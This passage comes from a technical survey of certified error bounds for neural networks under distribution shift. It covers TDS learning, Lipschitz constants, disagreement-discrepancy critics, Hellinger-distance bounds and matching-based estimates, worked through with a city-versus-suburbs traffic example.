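Training also makes networks steeper. Khromov and Singh trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on MNIST1D, a small benchmark whose inputs are lists of 40 numbers. The steepest slope at a training point rose from 0.37 to 24. With Λ = 24, k = 40, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the degree formula gives nearly 10,000, for a network that most engineers would consider a toy. (Here k is 40 because 256 neurons cannot depend on more than 40 independent directions when the input has only 40 coordinates.)

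Some measurements are more encouraging. In trained networks with up to five hidden layers on the same data, the steepest slope grew roughly as the square of the number of layers, while the bound (WL)ᵗ⁻¹ grows exponentially with depth. Five layers are too few to rule out exponential growth, but the measured slopes suggest that the theory overstates the effect of depth on networks trained in practice.

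### Width, radius and 1-Lipschitz networks

Photographs make the other factors in the degree formula much larger. At ResNet50's input resolution, a photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. The network's first layer applies 64 small filters at 12,544 positions, and each application counts as a separate neuron, so the layer has about 800,000 neurons. These can depend on at most 150,528 independent directions, so k never has to be larger than this. After the usual standardisation, pixel values have a mean square of around 1, so a typical photograph is a vector of length about √150,528, or 388.

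Engineers can also design each layer so that the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most 1. Khromov and Singh list several such methods, which have proved useful for certifying that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. They describe the wider practical impact of explicitly controlling Lipschitz constants as relatively muted. For certificates under distribution shift, such control would remove only one factor from the degree, no matter how accurate the network was.

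| Network | Λ | k | R | Degree ΛRk/ε for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, 512 neurons per layer, Λ computed from W | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 512 | 1 | about 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Same width, Λ assumed to be 10 | 10 | 512 | 1 | about 51,000 |
| Same width, 1-Lipschitz by design | 1 | 512 | 1 | about 5,100 |
| 1-Lipschitz network for photographs | 1 | 150,528 | 388 | about 580 million |

The Lipschitz constraint may not restrict a classifier's predictions, because dividing all of a network's outputs by Λ makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing which class has the highest score. This also shrinks the gaps between scores by a factor of Λ, so ε must shrink by the same factor, which leaves the ratio Λ/ε unchanged. A risk score between 0 and 1 has a fixed scale, so the constraint does exclude some functions and may raise opt and λ.

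The degrees in the table are sufficient, but a particular trained network may be much easier to approximate. Even so, neither a faster algorithm nor a better polynomial could make a certificate practical if it must cover every function with k = 512 and Λ = 10. The previous section's obstacle for convex sets applies here too.

Suppose the city scenes are spread evenly over the unit sphere in 512 dimensions, and the suburbs consist of 10²⁵⁰ points drawn at random from the same sphere. In so many dimensions, the chance that any two of these points lie within 0.1 of each other is negligible. A learner with fewer than 10¹²⁰ samples will almost surely not draw the same suburban point twice, so it has to accept.

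Suppose a narrow cone of height 1 and radius 0.1 is placed over each of a randomly chosen half of the suburban points. The resulting function is 10-Lipschitz and equals 0 at practically every city scene, so the learner can't tell from the city labels which suburban points have a risk of 1. The function also labels both distributions perfectly, so λ = opt = 0. The learner's best option is to predict about 0.5 everywhere in the suburbs, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.5.

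A practical certificate therefore has to assume more than smoothness. One option is to limit the number of weights, since a network with 25 million weights cannot place 10²⁵⁰ cones independently. Estimating the discrepancy would then take a moderate number of samples, but the computation might not be moderate, given the hardness results for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. Another is to assume some structure in the inputs. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and a certificate might exploit this if someone could state the structure precisely and test for it.

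### Attention and text

Language models and many recent image models are transformers, which rely on an operation called attention. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, one per token, where a token may be a piece of a word or a patch of an image. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. In the common dot-product form, the weights depend on exponentials of inner products between the vectors.

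Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds for a vision transformer because, as they note with reference to a 2020 paper by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, attention layers are not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs. Three tokens with one coordinate each are enough to see why. Let their values be 0, s and −s, and let the weight that the first token gives to each token be proportional to the exponential of the product of their two values. All the products are 0, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. If the first value rises from 0 to a tiny number u, the weight on s rises to about (1 + us)/3 and the weight on −s falls to about (1 − us)/3. The average becomes about

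u · (1/3 + 2s²/3)

The output changes about 67 times as much as the input when s = 10, and about 6,700 times as much when s = 100. No single constant bounds this ratio for every s.

On a ball of fixed radius R, the constant Λ is finite, so the kernel algorithm could in principle still apply. But Λ can grow as R², and the degree ΛRk/ε then grows as R³. The moment-matching algorithm for unbounded inputs needs a degree that grows almost linearly with R, which this approximation does not satisfy. Most transformers rescale the vectors before each attention layer, which keeps s bounded. But the rescaling can be very steep, because it magnifies small differences when the coordinates of a vector are nearly equal.

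Text raises a different problem because its inputs are discrete. Consider texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. We can encode each text as 50 million zeros and ones, with one coordinate for each combination of position and token. For any given text, the product of the 1,000 coordinates that equal 1 is 1 for that text and 0 for all others. Any function of such texts is therefore exactly a polynomial of degree at most 1,000, however irregular the network that computes it. But the polynomial may have one coefficient for each possible text, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ in total, so the certificate is still impractical.

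### Conditions on the data

The kernel algorithm also assumes that the training inputs are hypercontractive. As with traffic scenes, nobody can verify this for collections of photographs or text, because features too rare to appear in the data can make the constant C large. If a linear feature equals 1 in a share q of the inputs and 0 otherwise, C must be at least half the fourth root of 1/q. This lower bound is about 16 for a feature present in one input in a million and 89 for one present in one in a billion.

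This obstacle may be avoidable for images. Pixel values are bounded, so images lie in a ball, and the difference test from the previous section appears not to need hypercontractivity for such inputs.

Inputs that contain something entirely new are harder. Suppose every city camera leaves a strip at the bottom of the picture black, while some suburban cameras print a speed warning there. A feature that measures the strip's brightness is zero on all the training inputs and positive on some of the test inputs. The ratio of its mean square on the test inputs to its mean square on the training inputs is therefore infinite, so the kernel algorithm rejects even if only one scene in the suburban verification sample contains the warning.

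If the warning is common enough, every sound learner has to reject. Suppose it appears in 20% of suburban scenes, and the class contains both a function f and the function "f plus 1 if there is a warning", which agree on every city scene. If either could be the true labelling rule, the best compromise is to predict halfway between them. Whichever is true, this leaves an error of 0.5 on 20% of the scenes, for a root-mean-square error of 0.5 · √0.2, or about 0.22. No algorithm can certify an error of 0.1 unless the developer rules out one of the functions in advance. A developer who knows that the strip is irrelevant can crop it, but training a network by gradient descent gives no such assurance about the many directions in which the training data did not vary.

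### Tolerating harmless shifts

Many rejections are not forced in this way, but the definition guarantees acceptance only when the distribution has not shifted. Real deployments rarely meet that condition, because cameras, seasons and road surfaces all change the statistics of a scene. Larger samples make smaller shifts detectable, so a developer who collects more data to get a tighter certificate may see more rejections.

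Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, gave the first efficient algorithms for tolerant TDS learning. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Their learner must accept whenever this distance is at most a chosen tolerance θ. If it accepts, its share of wrong answers on the test distribution is at most

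O(λ) + 2θ + ε

where O(λ) stands for an unspecified constant times λ. If horses appear in 2% of suburban scenes instead of 1%, and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.01. A learner with θ = 0.01 has to accept, and the tolerance adds 0.02 to the error bound.

The results cover halfspaces, intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and logical formulas. The training inputs must be Gaussian or uniformly random bits, depending on the class. For halfspaces with noisy labels, the running time is d raised to a power of about 1/ε², similar to that of the earlier learners without tolerance.

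Those earlier learners compared moments, which makes them fragile. Goel and colleagues estimate that a test of moments up to degree n can reject a distribution at a distance of only ε divided by d raised to a power proportional to n. Their own learner limits how much larger the mean square of any low-degree polynomial may be on the test inputs than on the training inputs. If the test inputs exceed this limit, the learner removes some of them.

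1. Among the low-degree polynomials with a mean square of at most 1 on the training inputs, find the one with the largest mean square on the remaining test inputs.
2. If this mean square is below a fixed limit, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a threshold that the square of the polynomial exceeds much more often on test inputs than on training inputs.
4. Remove all test inputs above the threshold, and return to step 1.

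The procedure removes at most about 2θ + ε/2 of the test distribution when the total variation distance is at most θ. The learner accepts if the removed share is small enough. The removed inputs add at most that share to the error. On the remaining inputs, sandwiching polynomials transfer the error bound from the training distribution, with a larger constant.

The learner also accepts many shifts with a large total variation distance, as long as no event is more than about twice as likely in the test distribution as in training. If half of the city scenes show main roads and the suburbs contain only the other half, the distance is 0.5, but no kind of scene is more than twice as frequent in the suburbs as in the city. A predictor's average error in the suburbs is therefore at most twice its average error in the city.

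Goel and colleagues list the narrow range of training distributions as a limitation. They also warn that refusing to predict can lead to unfair outcomes if the rejected distributions contain many members of a minority group.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) extended tolerance to further yes-or-no classes in their work on Chow filtering. These include constant-depth logical circuits, decision trees whose nodes are halfspaces, classifiers based on the sign of a low-degree polynomial, and arbitrary functions of a few halfspaces. Their filter uses the outputs of the learned classifier as well as the inputs, and needs only the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials to be small, rather than its mean square. For any number r above 1 that the developer chooses, the share of wrong answers is at most

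λ_test + r · (λ_train + opt) + θ · r/(r − 1) + ε

where λ_train and λ_test are the two parts of λ. A small r protects against label noise but makes the tolerance expensive. With θ = 0.01, the tolerance adds 0.02 to the bound at r = 2 and 0.11 at r = 1.1. One choice of r gives the simpler bound λ + opt + 4√θ + ε, which has the best constants for λ and opt. But 4√θ is 0.4 when θ = 0.01, so with nearly noiseless labels r = 2 is much better.

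Both papers concern classifiers. For networks with numerical outputs, the kernel algorithm can probably tolerate some shifts after a small change, although this too is an inference from the published proof. Instead of requiring the ratio of mean squares to stay within a tiny margin of 1, the learner could accept any ratio up to a limit r. The distance between the fitted polynomial and the one that approximates f* could then grow by a factor of √r between the training and test inputs. By the argument at the end of the previous section, the error would be at most

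test(f*) + √r · train(f*)

plus a multiple of √r · ε. In the running example, f* has an error of 0.10 in the city and 0.05 in the suburbs. Allowing r = 2 would raise the main part of the bound from 0.15 to about 0.19. With enough samples and a limit slightly above r, the learner would accept every shift in which no event becomes more than r times as likely. It would no longer reject because horses had become twice as common or had disappeared.

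It would still reject a tiny share of entirely new scenes, because the ratio would be infinite. To tolerate them, the learner would have to remove outliers first, as the learners for classifiers do, and this would increase the error more than it does for classifiers. If the removed scenes make up 2% of the suburbs and the predicted scores are off by 1 on all of them, the share of bad predictions rises by only 0.02, but the root-mean-square error of an otherwise perfect predictor rises to √0.02, or about 0.14.

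## Error bounds for trained deep networks that rest on an untested condition

To apply the discrepancy bound from the previous section to a trained classifier h, a developer has to find the function in the class whose disagreement with h grows most between training and test inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, search for this function by gradient descent, which may not find it, and leave λ out of the bound. Their bound therefore depends on an assumption about the true labels of the test inputs.

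### A second classifier trained to disagree

Suppose that a trained network h sorts scenes into dangerous and safe, and that a single rule y* gives the correct label in both the city and the suburbs. For any other classifier g, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, g) = (share of test inputs on which h and g disagree) − (share of training inputs on which they disagree)

Disagreeing with y* is the same as being wrong, so

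test(h) = train(h) + Δ(h, y*)

The developer can't compute the last term without suburban labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier g, the critic, to agree with h on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. If

Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, g)

then test(h) is at most train(h) + Δ(h, g), which the developer can estimate from labelled city scenes and unlabelled suburban ones. With n held-out training examples and m held-out test inputs, a standard inequality adds a sampling term of

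√((n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

For δ = 0.01 and 10,000 scenes of each kind, this is 0.034. If h is wrong on 5% of city scenes, and the critic disagrees with h on 2% of city scenes and 25% of suburban ones, the bound is 0.05 + (0.25 − 0.02) + 0.034, or about 31%.

The critic is a linear classifier whose inputs are either the features of h (the outputs of its last hidden layer) or its logits (the scores h gives to the classes before picking the highest). Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic to predict the same class as h on training inputs, using an ordinary classification loss, and to score h's predicted class below the average of the others on test inputs, using a second loss. They repeat the training from several starting points and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

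### What the developer has to believe

Apart from sampling error, the condition Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, g) is equivalent to the bound itself, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the bound holds. It is useful because it restates the bound as a claim that a developer can think about, namely that the correct labels are no worse for h than the critic's labels. The claim is plausible because the critic is trained to make h look bad, while nobody chose the correct labels with h in mind. But a linear critic can use only what the features or logits contain, and the correct labels may depend on something else in the scene.

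Suppose that 20% of scenes in both places show a road that looks wet. These roads are wet in the city, where h correctly classifies them as safe, but icy in the suburbs. h computes the same features for both. A critic that classified these scenes as dangerous would disagree with h on 20% of scenes in each place, so the discrepancy would be zero. If the features have the same distribution in both places, no other critic gives a larger discrepancy, and the bound is close to train(h), while the true error in the suburbs is 20 percentage points higher.

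A TDS learner using the same features would also accept, but its guarantee would still hold. Any function of these features misclassifies either the wet roads or the icy ones, so λ is at least 0.20. The critic's bound omits λ, whereas the TDS bound includes it, although the user does not learn its value.

Rosenfeld and Garg also predicted that the condition would be less reliable for networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which adjust a network's features until a classifier can hardly tell training inputs from test inputs. A critic with discrepancy Δ can serve as such a classifier by guessing "city" where it agrees with h and "suburbs" where it does not. On an equal mix of city and suburban scenes, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. Training that pushes this accuracy towards 1/2 therefore pushes Δ towards zero, whatever the true test error is. Stavropoulos describes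 a similar danger for learners that reweight their training data to reduce the discrepancy, because the reweighting can increase λ by an arbitrary amount.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg ran experiments on 11 image collections covering everyday objects, satellite photographs and medical images. The shifts included blurred images, satellite photographs from later years, drawings in place of photographs, and real images in place of computer-generated ones. In some collections, the test images showed subtypes of each class that were missing from the training images. The networks were standard image classifiers with up to 121 layers, trained with five methods, two of which were domain-adversarial.

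The published percentages cover 90 combinations of network and shift for the ordinary training methods and 60 for the domain-adversarial ones. Every table row uses δ = 0.01 except the one without a sampling term.

| Input to the critic | Training of h | Bound held | Average gap between guaranteed and true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | ordinary | 90 of 90 | 28 points |
| Logits | ordinary | 89 of 90 | 15 points |
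| Logits, without the sampling term | ordinary | 68 of 90 | 8 points |
| Features | domain-adversarial | 60 of 60 | 19 points |
| Logits | domain-adversarial | 45 of 60 | 9 points |

With a gap of 15 points, a network that is right on 70% of test images gets a guarantee of about 55%. Part of the gap is due to small samples. Some test sets had as few as 68 images, for which the sampling term alone is at least 18 points. With logits and ordinary training, the bound failed once, overstating accuracy by only 0.1 points. With domain-adversarial training, it overstated accuracy by about 5 points on average when it failed.

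Four earlier methods, which estimate accuracy from the network's confidence, came closer on average, with errors of 7 to 11 points. But they overestimated accuracy in 70% to 88% of the ordinary cases. Rosenfeld and Garg also subtracted a safety margin fitted on the other image collections from these estimates. One adjusted method matched the average gap of 15 points and gave a valid bound in 94% of cases, but when it failed, it overestimated accuracy by nearly 9 points on average.

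The benchmarks have test labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg could check the condition afterwards. If the measured test error is far enough below the bound, the condition must have held, barring a sampling accident with a probability of at most one in a million. Among ordinary networks and shifts with at least 500 test images, this check proved the condition in 56% of cases for features and 26% for logits, and left the rest undecided.

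This is a good record, but the 90 combinations are not independent, because the three training methods were tested on the same 30 or so shifts. A developer also cannot know whether the suburbs resemble the benchmarks in the way that matters.

### Stronger and weaker critics

A critic that falls short of the largest possible discrepancy makes the bound too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimising the loss of Rosenfeld and Garg can produce such a critic, even with unlimited data and no restrictions on the critic. To maximise the discrepancy, a critic should disagree with h on every input that is more common in the test distribution than in the training distribution. With ten classes, however, the critic that minimises the loss agrees with h on inputs that are up to 1.8 times as common in the test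 distribution as in the training distribution. This happens because, when the critic's scores are tied, the gradient of the agreement part of the loss is 1.8 times as large as that of the disagreement part. With two classes the gradients are equally large, and the problem does not arise.

Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the critic gives to the class predicted by h. In a replication, the new loss reached the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network. With either loss, the bounds still failed more often than δ permits when δ was small. The replication included domain-adversarial networks, which may explain some of the failures. Marchant and colleagues also altered test images to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. They found that the new loss performed better than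 the older ones, but concluded that the assumptions behind such bounds may not always hold in practice.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, instead regard the critic as too pessimistic. Where city and suburban scenes overlap, the two parts of the loss conflict, and the critic may disagree with h on scenes that h has learned well. They train another classifier to tell the two kinds of scene apart, and give less weight to disagreement on suburban scenes that look like city ones. For ordinary networks and logits, this reduced the average gap from 15 points to 12, but the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. The 6.6% failure rate is well above the 1% that δ = 0.01 allows, so the new bound's conditions probably failed for some of the shifts.

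Mishra and Liu also derive a version of the critic's bound that includes λ, but they set λ to zero, arguing that the labelling rule is usually the same in both distributions. A shared rule justifies this only if some critic can reproduce the rule, and the icy roads example shows how a linear critic can fail to do so.

### Shifts within a stated distance

Another kind of bound needs no data from the suburbs. The developer states how far the test distribution may be from the training distribution, and the bound covers every distribution within that distance. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure this by the Hellinger distance H, where

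H² = 1 − Σ √(p(z)q(z))

The sum runs over all labelled scenes z, and p and q are their probabilities under the two distributions. (For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) The distance is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have nothing in common. The guarantee has the form

if H ≤ ρ, then test(h) ≤ C(ρ, training distribution)

For a classifier with a training error of e, the bound is

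C = e + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e)

This becomes simpler if we treat the list of all the values √p(z) as a vector of length 1. The part of this vector that belongs to misclassified scenes has a squared length of e. If a is the angle with sin²a = e, and φ is the angle with cos φ = 1 − ρ², the formula reduces to

C = sin²(a + φ)

A shift of distance ρ turns the vector by an angle φ, which can increase a by at most φ. The formula applies when a + φ is at most 90 degrees.

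For e = 0.10, the bound is 20% at ρ = 0.1, 32% at ρ = 0.2 and 46% at ρ = 0.3. The 20% bound is exact in the worst case, because doubling the share of misclassified scenes from 10% to 20% is a shift of distance 0.1. Much milder shifts can have the same distance. If 2% of suburban scenes are entirely new and the rest are like those in the city, the distance is also 0.1, but the error cannot exceed 12%.

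Weber and colleagues need only the mean and variance of the loss on training data, so their bound applies to networks of any size and structure. It works for any bounded loss, including the squared error of a risk score between 0 and 1. They computed bounds for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, with 99% confidence over the sampling of the data, and they describe these as the first non-trivial guarantees at that scale. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, and on Yelp reviews, they generated 100,000 random changes in the class frequencies, and the observed errors stayed within the bounds. *C-RAG* (2024) applies the same bound to language models that retrieve documents before they answer, and again requires a limit on the Hellinger distance.

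The weak point is ρ, because estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data remains largely an open problem, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge. Unlabelled data can at least show that a value of ρ is too small. For example, if a classifier can tell city scenes from suburban ones with 95% accuracy on an equal mix, the distance is at least 0.75, and the error bound for a network with 10% training error is above 98%. Photographs from two different places are often that easy to tell apart, even when a network does equally well on both.

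### Bounds that need test labels

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, estimate the size of the shift from data and do without λ. Their method matches training examples with test examples so that the average distance between matched inputs is small. Suppose the predictor h is L-Lipschitz, and a city scene x with score y is matched with a suburban scene x′ with score y′. By the triangle inequality,

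|y′ − h(x′)| ≤ |y − h(x)| + |y′ − y| + L · |x′ − x|

Averaging over all pairs shows that the mean absolute error on the test distribution is at most the mean absolute error on the training distribution, plus the average difference between matched labels, plus L times the average distance between matched inputs. The label term measures concept shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs, and the distance term measures covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone.

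Estimating the label term requires y′, so the method needs labelled examples from the test distribution. A developer who has them can measure the test error directly. With 1,000 scored suburban scenes and errors between 0 and 1, the average error on those scenes plus 0.048 is an upper bound on the test error with 99% confidence. Chen and Xia's estimate is more useful for diagnosis, since it shows whether a high bound comes from unfamiliar inputs or changed labels.

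They tried the method on three tasks:

- For predictions of enzyme stability, they trained a small network on 60 enzyme families and tested it on 120 others. The bounds lay mostly just above the true errors, and the label term was large.
- For handwritten digits whose colours changed between training and test, the bounds followed the test error well as training progressed.
- For photographs, paintings and other styles of picture, they used a 50-layer network. The bounds were looser but still rose and fell with the test error.

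In the two image tasks, the method took the network's features as its inputs, so L was the Lipschitz constant of the last layer alone. This avoided the very large constants of whole networks.

The plotted values are estimates rather than certified bounds. In high dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution look far apart, so Chen and Xia correct the distance term by subtracting the distances between halves of the same sample. Their matching also includes a small term that spreads each example over several partners. The convergence theorem for the distance estimate assumes this term is absent, while the theorem for the label estimate assumes it is present.

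### Assumptions, refusal and trained networks

| Method | Assumption about the test distribution | Can it refuse? | Does it apply to a trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDS certificate | none about the inputs, but the labels are bounded and the guarantee includes the unknown λ | yes, by rejecting the test data | in practice, at most to the last layer |
| Disagreement discrepancy | the correct labels are no worse for the network than the critic's | only if the developer adds a limit | yes, if it is a classifier |
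| Hellinger bound | its distance from the training distribution is at most ρ | no, since it uses no test data | yes, with any bounded loss |
| Matching with test labels | no limit on the shift, but the developer needs labelled test data | only if the developer adds a limit | yes, if its Lipschitz constant is known |

The developer could easily add a limit to the critic's bound and deploy the network only if the bound is at most 20%. If nothing has shifted, every fixed critic has a discrepancy of zero, so with enough data a network with a training error of 10% would pass. This resembles completeness, and the bound of just over 10% is much lower than the 3·opt + ε of the standard TDS definition. But the developer gives up soundness, because in the example of the icy roads the same network would also pass, with a true error of 30%.
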